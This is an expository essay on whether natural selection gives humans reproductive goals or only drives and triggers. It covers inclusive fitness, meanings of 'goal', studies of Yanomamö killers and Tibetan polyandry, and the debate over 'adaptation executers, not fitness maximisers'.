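# Whether genes fix human goals or only triggers for behaviour

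## Natural selection, drives and the meanings of "goal"

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Every ancestor of every living person reproduced, and some people conclude from this that DNA gives humans drives directed at reproduction, so that someone who lives for other things has in some sense gone wrong. Others reply that genes build only appetites, ways of learning, and triggers (cues that set off a response or a feeling without the organism representing what the response is for), and that people make flexible life plans out of these. Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar question, because what a trained system steers toward may differ from the score used to adjust it during training. The dispute about people depends largely on what "goal" means, and on some biology that has to be explained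 first.

### Selection and inclusive fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that parents pass to their offspring and that cells use to build and run a body. Copying errors produce variants of a gene. When a variant causes its carriers to leave more surviving offspring than other animals, it makes up a larger share of the next generation. This process involves no foresight or preference, and a small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. In the simplest model, where each offspring has one parent and inherits exact copies of its genes, a variant whose carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring goes from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 460 generations.

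An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Many traits are not adaptations. Chance can make a useless variant common in a small population, and a lineage's history can prevent a better design from evolving. For example, the vertebrate eye has a blind spot, which the octopus eye lacks, and no series of useful intermediate forms led vertebrates to an eye without one.

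The classical theory counted only an animal's own offspring, so it could explain why animals disadvantage themselves to care for their young, but not why they sometimes do so to help others. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) considered a gene, G, that inclines its carrier to help. Whether or not the helper gains, G spreads if it is more common among the genes that the help adds to the population than in the population as a whole. This can happen when the helper aids a relative, who is more likely than average to carry G too.

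Biologists now write the condition, Hamilton's rule, as rB > C. B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, C is the number the helper forgoes, and r is their relatedness, the expected fraction of genes that the two share through common descent. For full siblings r is 0.5. If a woman inherited a gene from her mother, her sister had a one in two chance of receiving the same copy, because the mother had two copies at that place in her DNA and passed one at random to each child. The same is true of genes from the father.

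With r = 0.5 the rule becomes B > 2C. Suppose the woman has one fewer child because she helps her sister. If the sister raises three extra children as a result, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for such helping spreads. If she raises two, the gene neither spreads nor declines, and if she raises only one, it declines. For half-siblings r is 0.25, so B must exceed 4C. Hamilton remarked that an animal acting on this principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer.

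In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) named the quantity that selection tends to increase under these conditions "inclusive fitness". It measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps, and its definition is stricter than popular accounts suggest. It equals the number of the organism's own adult offspring, minus those it owes to help from others, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by r. For example, a woman might raise three children, one of whom she could not have raised without her mother's help, and help her sister raise two more than the sister would have managed alone. Her inclusive fitness is then 3 − 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 3. The sister's other children are not counted.

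Field biologists have estimated the quantities in the rule. Some adult long-tailed tits, small birds, help to feed broods that are not their own. According to *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, helping lowers a helper's survival rate by 0.23, which becomes a loss of 0.0287 once the calculation includes the birds' relatedness to their own future young. The help yields about 0.29 extra male offspring that survive to join the breeding population (the study counts only males). The average helper's relatedness to the brood is just 0.16, compared with 0.5 for a sibling. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.29 gives a benefit of about 0.047, which still exceeds the loss of 0.0287.

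Biologists have long disagreed about how widely Hamilton's rule holds. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, cites positions ranging from the claim that it almost never holds to the claim that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of selection itself. Much of the difficulty comes from non-additive effects, as when two helpers together achieve far more than twice what one does. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* states that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are non-additive. The sibling arithmetic above still holds because its costs and benefits do add.

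A tit does not do these calculations. Hamilton wrote only that, under his model, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". The model tracks gene frequencies and has no term for what goes on in an animal's head.

### Why a trait evolved and how it works

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler near his house in New Hampshire had started flying south one night in late August. What biologists call the proximate cause was the bird's physiology and the seasonal change that triggered its departure. The ultimate cause was that earlier warblers that migrated left descendants, who inherited the tendency. "Ultimate" here means further back in history, though it can be misread as higher in rank or more important to the bird.

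Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, drew finer distinctions in 1963, separating four questions that one can ask about any behaviour. For eating, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Question | Answer for eating | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Function: how did it help ancestors reproduce? | Food supplied the energy and material they needed to survive and breed | Ultimate |
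| Phylogeny: how did it arise in the lineage? | Animals ate long before there were people, who inherit the gut and much of the appetite system from earlier vertebrates | Ultimate |
| Mechanism: how does it work now? | Signals from the gut and from fat tissue reach the brain and raise or lower appetite | Proximate |
| Ontogeny: how does it develop in one life? | A newborn sucks by reflex; a child learns what counts as food and when meals come | Proximate |

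These answers are compatible. Someone can eat at one o'clock because the office closes for lunch and also because they descend from animals that needed food. Evolution also affects what animals learn easily. Rats that fall ill after a meal readily connect the illness with the smell of the food but not with a sound they heard, though which foods they come to avoid depends on their experience.

### Four things called a goal

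Hunger is a drive, an internal state that pushes an animal toward a class of behaviour. Saying that hunger has a goal can mean at least four different things.

The word "goal" may refer to the outcome that selection favoured. Ancestral animals that felt hungry in good time left more descendants, directly or through relatives, than those that did not. This is a fact about past populations, and a hungry animal need not contain any representation of it.

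It may instead be a claim about evolved function, the effect for which selection kept a trait, whether or not the organism wants or knows of it. Hunger's evolved function is to get the animal to eat before its reserves run out. This is much narrower than reproduction, which hunger helps only by getting the animal fed. Philosophers disagree about what fixes a function, and the definition used here is historical. The philosopher Philippa Foot warned against inferring a purpose in the organism from the function of an activity. She wrote that plants grow upwards to reach the light, but that it is fanciful to say her honeysuckle is trying to.

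A "goal" can also be the set point of a control loop. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) describes a control loop as a system that measures some quantity, compares the result with a set point and acts to reduce the error. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. In an animal, shrinking fat stores change the hormonal signals that reach the brain, appetite rises, and eating refills the stores. This kind of loop doesn't require a mental picture of food. Researchers dispute whether the body defends a single level of fat or a looser range, but either way the loop exists in the animal now, and an experimenter can look for it by disturbing the quantity and watching whether it returns.

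A represented goal does need something like a picture. It is a state of affairs that a mind represents and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. A woman who wants noodles from the shop by the station walks there, finds it shut, and tries the place across the road. Her behaviour changes with the obstacle while the state she is after stays the same. (Telling such a goal apart from a mere trigger takes experiments, since a single successful walk to the shop would look the same in either case.)

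A hunger strike shows how the four meanings of "goal" differ. The striker's ancestors left descendants partly because hunger made them eat. His hunger is pressing him to eat, as it evolved to do, and his body's energy loop is registering a shortage. His represented goal is a concession from the government, and he is refusing food to get it. The question of what "the" goal of his condition is has several correct answers, depending on which meaning is intended.

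### The argument in four steps

In 2006 a visitor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, wondered whether evolution had made an "error" in allowing people to think. Reproduction was their "ultimate goal", the visitor supposed, and yet some people now plan to have no children. Set out in full, the reasoning behind worries of this kind runs:

1. Natural selection kept the DNA that spread.
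2. So DNA builds drives directed at reproduction.
3. So reproduction is people's basic goal.
4. So people who live otherwise are malfunctioning.

The opening step is ordinary biology if "kept" means only that lineages with certain traits grew and others shrank. But a reader may take the word to imply that selection, or DNA itself, was aiming for the favoured outcome.

In step 2, "directed at reproduction" could mean that a drive has an evolved function that contributes to reproduction, as hunger does by making the animal eat. It could also mean that the drive steers the animal toward reproduction itself, as a set point or a represented goal would. Evidence for the first, weaker claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the second.

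Step 3 moves from drives, which are parts of a person, to the whole person, and from what those parts evolved to do to what the person pursues. Biologists' shorthand makes this move easier. *Extraordinary siblings*, a paper on sibling relationships, takes as a first approximation the principle that "each organism is built to maximize its fitness in its ancestral environments", and it is easy to slip from "built to" to "has the goal of". The word "basic" is also ambiguous, since a basic goal might be the one with the oldest causes, the one that motivates most strongly, or the one for whose sake a person does everything else. The goal we attribute to an organism also depends on the time span we consider. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, observe that it is equally legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey and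 that its goal is to produce offspring, although the two descriptions apply over very different lengths of time.

The last step needs a standard for malfunction, which could be what a mechanism was selected, built or meant to do. The same person can be malfunctioning by one of these standards and not by another. The step also risks treating a description as a judgement of worth. Lange (2006), the philosopher who answered the visitor, identified both this risk and the one in step 3. He wrote that speaking of a creature's goal suggests that the creature has the goal consciously in mind, and that its worth depends partly on how well it achieves that goal. Neither claim is part of evolutionary theory.

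### Whether biology may speak of goals at all

Steps 2 and 3 also depend on the assumption that organisms have goals. Biologists have long been suspicious of talk about goals, and many defend it only as shorthand. The usual distinction is between teleology, actually having a goal, and teleonomy, behaving as if one had a goal.

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne defend a strict version of this caution. They argue against writers who ascribe to every organism, with or without a nervous system, a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that goal-directedness itself needs explaining, and that selection explains it, together with the feedback mechanisms that selection has tuned. They recognise a biological kind of goal-directedness, which is adaptation,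 and a cognitive kind, which depends on mental representation and is perhaps found in very few lineages. They see no third kind that yeast, ferns and mammals all share.

Their best argument is that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. Many-celled organisms tend toward death from all sorts of starting points and despite disturbances, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. Judging by what seems good for the animal does not help either. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that their bodies break down and they die soon after, while males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. The frenzy looks self-destructive to a human observer, but whether it is adaptive depends on which males leave more offspring, and answering that requires going back to selection. The wider worry, DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026), is that applying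 agency, a psychological concept, to all of biology risks crediting every living thing with a hidden self-awareness.

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that there is no life without agency. Levin and Resnik give a more testable version, in which a system has a goal if the tools of control theory or behavioural science let us predict and control it well. Their test is how little an experimenter has to specify. They cite work in which a stimulus over the first 24 hours led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over the following year and a half, without the experimenters directing each cell. They do not think that cells are intelligent in the way people are, and they accept that some physical mechanism underlies every case.

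The leg result shows that a brief cue can trigger a long, well-organised process. It does not by itself show that the tissue was pursuing a leg, because a stored routine that runs to completion once triggered would look much the same. Embryos that still reach a normal form after a disturbance are better evidence of a goal, though they support a goal in the set-point sense more clearly than in the represented sense. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Levin and Resnik count any working control loop as having a goal, even a thermostat, while DiFrisco and Gawne reserve the term for adaptation and for minds. There is also some doubt about how many biologists hold the criticised view. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof but objects that the critique is aimed too broadly.

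Bourrat and Barron look for a rule that working biologists could use. They ask whether an entity placed at random in its normal surroundings can keep itself going and reproduce. A whole animal usually can, which makes it a candidate for having goals, but a human gene cannot, because it depends on a particular position in the DNA and on the cell's copying machinery. Talk of what a gene is "trying" to do may still be useful, in the way that "the heart is for pumping blood" is useful, but it is shorthand and can mislead. For example, biologists once described worker bees as servants of the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

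By this test, a person is a much better candidate for having goals than the person's DNA, but the test does not settle what those goals are. Levin and Resnik list reproduction as one possible goal alongside shelter, companionship, profit and living a good life. DiFrisco and Gawne, though strict about yeast and ferns, accept that humans can invent goals with no direct tie to fitness, such as those in sport.

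## The claim that people are built to maximise reproduction

Someone could accept that DNA has no goals and still think that people are built with the overriding goal of leaving as many descendants as they can. In the 1970s and 1980s, some anthropologists and biologists came close to claiming this. They worked in or near sociobiology, the study of social behaviour through its effects on the spread of genes, and hoped to show that customs as different as cousin marriage and blood feuds helped people have more children. Some of their sharpest critics were fellow Darwinians, including Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology. Researchers in that field look for the mental mechanisms that natural selection produced and focus much less on how many children people have.

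### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that every animal has a single general rule built into it. Robin Dunbar, who studies the social behaviour of primates and people, wrote in 1988 that a species has varied social systems because one "deep structure rule" is expressed differently in different surroundings. His example was "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". On this view, a herder with one wife and a chief with five are following the same rule. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) quotes the passage to attack it. Dunbar himself called it a serious mistake to infer that genes dictate behaviour. He thought sociobiologists should study how behaviour affects the spread of genes, whatever causes the behaviour. His rule might therefore only summarise outcomes, though "deep structure" sounds like something in the head.

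A more modest version is that people strive to reproduce, without specifying the mechanism. In a 1988 study of marriage in Tibet, J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook wrote that the central Darwinian prediction is that humans are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". The word "unconsciously" makes the prediction hard to refute by asking people what they want, because someone who denies wanting many children may still be striving for them.

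The weakest version of the claim replaces the single aim of reproduction with many hidden motives, each directed at some component of fitness, such as beating rivals of one's own sex or finding a partner with good genes. On this view, a man need not want descendants, but at some level he wants several of the things that used to produce them.

### Counts of children among the Yanomamö and in Tibet

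The best-known evidence came from Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who spent years among the Yanomamö, who live in the forest on the border of Venezuela and Brazil. In 1988 he compared men who had killed with men who had not. He could tell them apart because Yanomamö killers go through a purification ritual. The 137 killers had an average of 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, compared with 1.59 children and 0.63 wives for the 243 other men.

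Much of that gap is due to age. Nearly a third of the non-killers were under 25, when few Yanomamö men have children, while only five of the killers were that young. Chagnon also compared men of similar ages and found a smaller difference that still favoured the killers. Among men over 40, the oldest group, killers averaged 6.99 children and non-killers 4.19. If the non-killers had the same mix of ages as the killers but kept their own average in each age group, they would have had about 3 children each, still well short of the killers' 4.91.

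Brian Ferguson, another anthropologist, argued in 1989 that even the comparison within age groups was unreliable. Headmen tend to have killed and to have several wives, so their position might explain both the killings and the children. Chagnon had also counted only living men. Killing invites revenge, and a man who killed at twenty and died childless at twenty-two does not appear in the figures. Leaving out such men overstates how many children killers had on average, and nobody can calculate by how much from the published averages.

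Crook and Crook compared the reproductive records of Tibetans in polyandrous marriages, where one woman has several husbands, with those of Tibetans in other marriages. They concluded that polyandry raised reproduction in some of the conditions Tibetans have recently faced. The husbands are often brothers, and although sharing a wife limits them to one woman's pregnancies, it keeps the family's land in one piece. Suppose a farm split in two would let each of two brothers raise one child, while the undivided farm would let them and their shared wife raise three. Sharing would then give each brother an average of one and a half children instead of one.

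### Why such counts do not reveal psychological design

Symons would have objected to using these studies even if every figure in them were correct. He thinks counting the children of living people is a poor way to find out whether a trait is an adaptation. The structure of the eye's lens shows that it is for focusing light, so there is no need to compare the family sizes of people with good and bad eyesight. An adaptation can even be associated with having fewer children. If fever fights infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the smallest families, because they were the most ill.

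The number of children a person has is not even a good measure of fitness. Symons cites the theoretical biologist Alan Grafen, who defined fitness as the average number of offspring produced by a given design of animal. A man with a poor design may have eight children, while one with an excellent design may be struck by lightning at nineteen.

In one of Symons's examples, people who step out of the way of an oncoming truck probably have more children than people who do not. That difference does not show how people see the truck, judge its speed or move their legs, and it would be silly to infer from it that the brain contains a truck detector. Experiments on vision and movement would help explain these abilities, and the experimenter would not need to know how many children the participants had.

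Chagnon's figures likewise don't show what Yanomamö men want. Men who kill might have more children because feared men find wives more easily, because men who make alliances well succeed in both war and marriage, or because some men are aiming at large families. Each explanation would produce similar figures. Paul Turke, an anthropologist who defended this kind of research, thought the figures favoured the idea that Yanomamö men strive for a fierce reputation as a conditional strategy, in which one inherited rule produces fierceness in some circumstances and different behaviour in others. Symons points out that Chagnon had measured killings, not reputations. Chagnon himself assumed only that people copy successful social strategies and pursue what their culture esteems. The study did not test even that assumption, because he would hardly have concluded that humans are unable to copy success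 if killers had turned out to have fewer children.

Another problem with the Tibetan case is that the conditions in which Crook and Crook found that polyandry increased reproductive success included landed estates, inheritance by the eldest son, monasteries and taxes, all too recent for selection to have produced a response to them. Crook and Crook claimed only that a disposition to learn adaptively is inherited, not marriage strategies themselves. The brothers may have reasoned that half a farm could not feed a family, which would lead to the same marriages and the same number of children.

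Symons allows that counts of this kind have some indirect value. Together with historical and archaeological evidence, Chagnon's work suggests that violence between groups was a normal part of the conditions in which humans evolved, and that violent men were not mainly misfits. This helps to describe the problems that ancestral minds faced. The claim that people are built to maximise reproduction is about how those minds dealt with the problems, which is a separate question.

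### The argument against a general maximiser

A more basic problem with Dunbar's rule is that no mind could work by it. Symons credits this argument to Cosmides and Tooby.

The argument starts from the premise that selection acted on designs in the past. According to *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), an organism's genes are fixed at conception, so the conditions of its own life cannot have shaped them. When an animal behaves adaptively today, it does so because it has mechanisms that served its ancestors and because its surroundings still resemble theirs in the ways those mechanisms depend on. This premise alone does not rule out a general mechanism for maximising reproduction, since selection might have built one long ago.

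The next premise is that selection shapes behaviour only through the mechanisms that produce it. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, compare behaviour with digestion. Selection produced teeth, saliva, an acid-filled stomach and a colon, and digestion is what happens when these operate. Likewise, behaviour is what happens when mechanisms in the brain operate on information. For instance, whether running helps or harms an animal's reproduction depends on whether the animal is running away from a lion or toward one. Selection can therefore favour running only by favouring a mechanism that links the sight of a lion to running away.

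Such a mechanism can use only information that the animal can get from its environment. A woman living 20,000 years ago with a day's food to spare could have given it to either her own son or her sister's. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping the nephew would spread when rB > C. To apply the rule directly, she would have had to know how many more children each boy would eventually have if he ate that day, which nobody would know for decades. But she did know whom she had grown up with and which boy looked thinner. A tendency to feed hungry children, and to favour those of people she grew up with, could have helped her genes spread fairly well without her mind representing the rule. Cosmides and Tooby note that animals can recognise kin by early familiarity or physical resemblance, and that different species may use different cues for this.

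The instruction "maximise" is also too general to guide behaviour by itself. Symons, using an analogy of Turke's, says that a mind with only this rule would be like a chess program with only the rule "win", which is no help in choosing a move. A working program needs some way to generate moves and tell good positions from bad ones. Similarly, an animal must be able to tell food from poison and relatives from strangers, and once it has enough of these abilities, the general instruction adds nothing to its behaviour.

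In *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2005) conclude that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers". Organisms run the mechanisms they inherited, whether or not this leads to more descendants today. Past reproduction explains why these mechanisms exist, but the mechanisms need not detect reproduction or aim at it.

Ed Hagen, an anthropologist who worked with Tooby and Cosmides, overstates the step about information when he says that nobody can compute current fitness without time travel, and that maximising it is therefore impossible. People often pursue future quantities they can't compute. An investor can't compute the value of her pension in 2060, but she can try to make it as large as possible by relying on things that tend to go with high returns. A fitness maximiser could likewise treat health, food and willing partners as signs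 of future descendants, but it would need to know which signs to trust. An animal gets very little feedback in one life about its number of grandchildren, and gets it too late to use. The knowledge would have to be inherited, and then selection would have built the particular mechanisms that the maximiser was supposed to make unnecessary.

The chess analogy looks weaker now than it did in 1990, because a program has since learned to play extremely well from the results of games against itself. The program, AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind described in 2017, was given the rules of chess but no human games or advice. But besides the goal of winning, AlphaZero had procedures for searching through moves and learning from results, and it played tens of millions of games, each with a clear result. An animal cannot repeat its life and adjust its behaviour according to how many grandchildren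 it had. The nearest biological equivalent to those millions of games is the long series of the animal's ancestors, who passed on the mechanisms it inherited.

Cosmides and Tooby also conclude that the mind consists largely of specialised programs for tasks such as choosing mates, avoiding disease and detecting cheats. This conclusion needs more support than the claim that the mind is not simply a fitness maximiser. In *Adaptation Versus Phylogeny* (1989), they appeal to artificial intelligence research, which at the time seemed to show that a machine needed a lot of built-in knowledge specific to its task even to move a few blocks around. Machines have since learned many tasks from large amounts of data with far less built in, so that support has weakened. A mind with a few powerful ways of learning and some inborn likes and dislikes would also execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

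The argument is also consistent with people wanting children. Selection could have built a liking for babies, or even a specific wish to have some, because a baby is something a person can see and hold. That motive would compete with others, such as hunger and the wish for sleep. A person could also decide to have as many descendants as she can and plan her life accordingly. She would have a represented goal, and she would need her ordinary knowledge of the world to pursue it. The argument rules out only the claim that human minds in general are built with this goal and nothing more specific underlying it.

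### Sweet taste and other cases where desire and reproduction separate

The taste for sugar shows how a mechanism can serve reproduction without containing any reference to it. Ancestral humans found sugar mainly in ripe fruit and honey, and its energy was valuable because they were often short of food. Those who enjoyed sweet things ate more of them and, on average, left more descendants. Those descendants inherited tongue receptors that respond to sugar molecules and nerve connections that make the signal pleasant. The receptors do not measure how much energy the eater needs or how many children the eater will have.

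When sugar was scarce, the foods that tasted sweet were mostly ones that helped people reproduce, but in a modern shop they often aren't. The essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Our taste buds are the same as they were 50,000 years ago, and they make ice cream delicious even to someone whose doctor has told him to stop eating it.

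The artificial sweetener saccharin activates the sweet receptors but supplies practically no energy. Someone who wanted sweetness only for energy, and energy only for the sake of descendants, would lose interest in a diet drink after reading the label. Many people buy the drink because it has almost no calories, so they evidently want the taste itself. Their tongues are responding to the chemical feature that used to indicate energy.

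Symons argues that the taste for sugar is an adaptation because of what it did for people's ancestors, whether or not it does people any good today. He also suggests that we may learn more about human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from the diet of hunter-gatherers. When food is scarce, it is hard to tell whether someone is eating because the food tastes sweet or because she needs the energy. New foods help separate these explanations, as an experimenter would try to do.

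The claim that people strive for reproductive success, consciously or not, has similar trouble explaining cases where that striving should be visible. Tooby and Cosmides observe that men will pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, but sperm banks have to pay men to donate. A donor can have several children with almost no effort or expense. If men were striving for descendants, even unconsciously, one would expect them to be eager to donate. The simplest explanation is that men want sex and did not evolve to want what a sperm bank offers.

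Such cases occur among hunter-gatherers as well as in rich societies, where people also have far fewer children than they could afford. Symons gives one from the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco and cannabis, both of which had reached them recently, and smoking badly damaged their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to earn enough to smoke for twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods. Smokers were poorer than other men, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives.

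A researcher who believes that people strive to maximise reproduction has to look for a hidden reproductive benefit in all the walking the Efe do to get tobacco and cannabis. There may be one, but nothing in the evidence suggests it. If the Efe are executing adaptations, the walking needs no special explanation, because nicotine and the active substances in cannabis act directly on brain systems that evolved before anyone smoked.

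### Why maximising models often predict well

Biologists who study wild animals nevertheless assume maximisation all the time, and the assumption often works. One of its successes concerns animals that feed on scattered patches of food, each of which yields less the longer the animal stays. Suppose a bird takes four minutes to fly between bushes and finds 10 berries in its first minute on a bush, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the minutes that follow. Counting the flight, its average intake depends on when it leaves:

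| Minutes on each bush | Berries eaten | Total minutes with flight | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 28 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 9 | 3.3 |

The bird does best by leaving after four minutes, because a fifth would yield only 2 berries and it can average 3.5 by moving on. By the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch when the patch's yield falls to the best average rate available overall. Tooby and Cosmides accept that foraging animals approximately follow the theorem. But a bird could come close to it without computing averages, by leaving whenever it has gone a certain time without finding food. Birds whose waiting time suited their habitat would have raised more young than birds that gave up too early or too late.

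In habitats like the ancestral one, a model in which the animal maximises reproduction and a model in which it follows an inherited rule of thumb make nearly the same predictions, so the success of maximising models there does not show which is right. The predictions differ when the surroundings change in a way the rule does not respond to. The maximiser should then adjust, while the animal with the rule carries on as before. Cosmides and Tooby make the general point that behaviour exactly matches the mechanisms that cause it but only approximately matches the strategies that promote fitness.

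Tooby and Cosmides accept maximising models as aids to thought. A biologist can use such a model to work out what a well-designed animal would do, and so what kind of mechanism to look for. They object when researchers find that behaviour fits the model and treat the fit as the explanation. They compare the fit to the matching coastlines of Africa and the Americas, which needed an explanation themselves and had none until geologists worked out how continents move.

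Human behaviour also tracks fitness to some extent. The biologist Richard Alexander, who did much to apply the theory of selection to human societies, wrote in 1979 that culture does not follow the interests of the genes precisely, but has followed them over history "much more closely than we might have imagined". Population growth gives him some support. Tooby remarked to Symons that people cannot have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are far more of them than there were before it. Farming villages were new to a species that had always hunted and gathered, so this growth needs some explanation.

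Turke's explanation was consciousness. People can imagine how a situation might turn out and choose accordingly, and he thought this ability evolved to deal with the new social conditions that culture keeps producing. This is a better proposal than Dunbar's rule, because it names an ability that people plainly have. But being able to imagine different futures does not determine which one a person prefers. A man can vividly imagine having ten children and not want them. For this ability to make people maximise fitness, they would also have to rank the futures they imagine by how many descendants each contains, and Turke offered no independent evidence that they do.

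Symons thinks that nothing definite about the mind follows from Alexander's claim. If people behave adaptively to some degree, something in them must produce that behaviour to the same degree, whatever that something is. His complaint is fair when applied to mechanisms. But as a claim about outcomes, Alexander's could have turned out false, so it is interesting that it is partly true. People in a new environment still eat, form couples, look after their children and avoid danger, and in most of the environments humans have lived in, that has been enough to keep their numbers up.

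In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it is reasonable to describe an organism as an agent pursuing fitness when its traits work together toward a single end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. A bird's wings, eyesight and appetite meet this condition because they all contribute to survival and reproduction. On this view, a biologist can say that the bird as a whole is designed for fitness, and this tells us about its evolved functions. It does not imply that the bird represents fitness or adjusts its behaviour to increase it, and the claim that humans strive to reproduce needs that kind of link between fitness and behaviour.

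### Hidden motives for parts of fitness

The idea that people have many hidden motives survives most of these objections, because each motive could have a fairly specific aim. The philosopher David Buller attacked the idea in *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that Hagen reprints with his own comments inserted in *Response to Buller*. Buller argues that evolutionary psychologists deny that people want fitness, then reintroduce the idea as a set of narrower hidden motives. He quotes two researchers, Robin Baker and Mark Bellis, who found that women were more likely to have sex with someone other than their regular partner around ovulation. They interpreted the woman's desire as the conscious expression of an unconscious motive to obtain better genes than her partner could supply.

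Buller accepts that the brain has unconscious processes. For example, it works out how far away a cup is by comparing the images from the two eyes, without anyone being aware of it. Discovering this explains how people see depth but doesn't change anyone's view of what they want. A hidden motive is different, because if a woman really wants good genes and only thinks she wants her lover, she is mistaken about herself, as though another person inside her were making the decisions.

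He thinks the error comes from two meanings of "in order to". Saying that I went to the freezer in order to get ice cream means that a representation of getting ice cream was among the causes of my going. Saying that a male lion killed cubs in order to bring their mother back into heat means that, among ancestral lions, killing cubs had this effect and the killers left more young as a result. The lion need not have had that outcome in mind. A writer who uses the same words for both can easily combine them in one explanation and say that a woman wants her lover in order to get good genes. The good genes then seem like something she wants more deeply than the man.

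Hagen agrees that it is wrong to infer motives in this way, and he calls the remarks by Baker and Bellis wrong too. He adds that some prominent evolutionists have made the mistake, apparently including Hamilton. But he denies that it is common or that evolutionary psychology depends on it. He says the writers Buller criticises often used "unconscious" clumsily, to set aside the question of what people intend.

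Buller and Hagen disagree most clearly about bodily symmetry. Some researchers had proposed that women look for symmetrical men when choosing a partner outside a stable relationship, because symmetry went with good genes in the past. Buller argues that information affects behaviour only when there is a matching desire, so information about a man's genes could affect a woman's behaviour only if she also had a motive concerning genes. Hagen replies that her mind draws no conclusion about genes. It registers symmetry unconsciously, so she finds the man attractive, and she wants an attractive man. The link between symmetry and genes explains why people evolved to find symmetry attractive, but her mind does not have to represent that link. (Later studies have cast doubt on some of the findings about ovulation and mate choice, but the argument does not depend on them.) Hagen therefore defends evolutionary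 psychology by giving up the hidden motive, which is more or less what Buller wanted.

Buller also argues that hidden motives of this kind would work better than they seem to. Baker and Bellis had suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following unconscious programming. If so, Buller asks, why don't men do it far more often, and why don't women keep forgetting their pills? One possible answer is that the hidden motives belong to specialised mechanisms that can't detect a contraceptive. Buller replies that selection would have favoured a mind that hands a problem over to general reasoning when a specialised mechanism keeps failing. Hagen rejects this, arguing that evolution can't produce a general-purpose adaptation, which many psychologists would dispute. A simpler objection is that selection could have built such a handover only if failures of this sort had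 kept recurring among our ancestors, and reliable contraception is much too new for that. Buller's question about the pills still has force, but it shows only that hidden motives, if they exist, are not very good at getting around contraception.

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed cases across cultures in which parents had killed a baby. In nearly every case, they judged, the killing increased the parents' own chances of reproducing, because the child was unlikely to live, the parents lacked the means to raise it, or the husband was not the father. They found one clear exception among the Yanomamö, where a taboo forbids a woman to have sex from the time she discovers a pregnancy until the child is weaned. Some young couples had killed their babies to resume their sex lives sooner, a motive Daly and Wilson thought inconsistent with the predictions of evolutionary theory.

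Buller says that pursuing sex at the expense of a child looks paradoxical only to someone who assumes that the desire for sex is subordinate to a desire for reproduction. If people want sex for its own sake, and sex merely tended to produce children among their ancestors, then the behaviour is not surprising. Hagen answers that Daly and Wilson were asking a different question, which was why parents' feelings for each other had outweighed their feelings for their baby. He thinks they were right to ask, because parents usually have strong feelings of both kinds, and evolutionary theory would seem to predict that feelings for the baby should be stronger when the two conflict.

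Hagen has identified a real puzzle. A theory of separate motives still has to explain how strong each one is, and people whose lust regularly outweighed their parental love would have left few descendants. But he describes the puzzle as a contest between two desires, which also counts against a hidden goal of reproduction governing both, because such a goal should have tipped the balance towards the baby. A few couples under an unusual taboo are weak evidence about human motives in general, but they fit the view that the desires for sex and parenthood are separate and that neither serves a deeper wish for descendants.

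Hagen is more convincing when he insists that people can be wrong about their own motives. Three men might be angry because their partners went out for the evening. One says that it is wrong for women to be out at night, another that his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third that he is jealous of his partner's male friend. All three may be jealous, and the first two may not know it. Buller allows for this too, since his own example of an unconscious state is the jealousy Pat feels, unawares, when Kim flirts with Leslie. A person can be jealous without admitting it, but his behaviour can still show it. The second man's would, for instance, if he stayed calm when his partner broke a promise in order to visit her sister.

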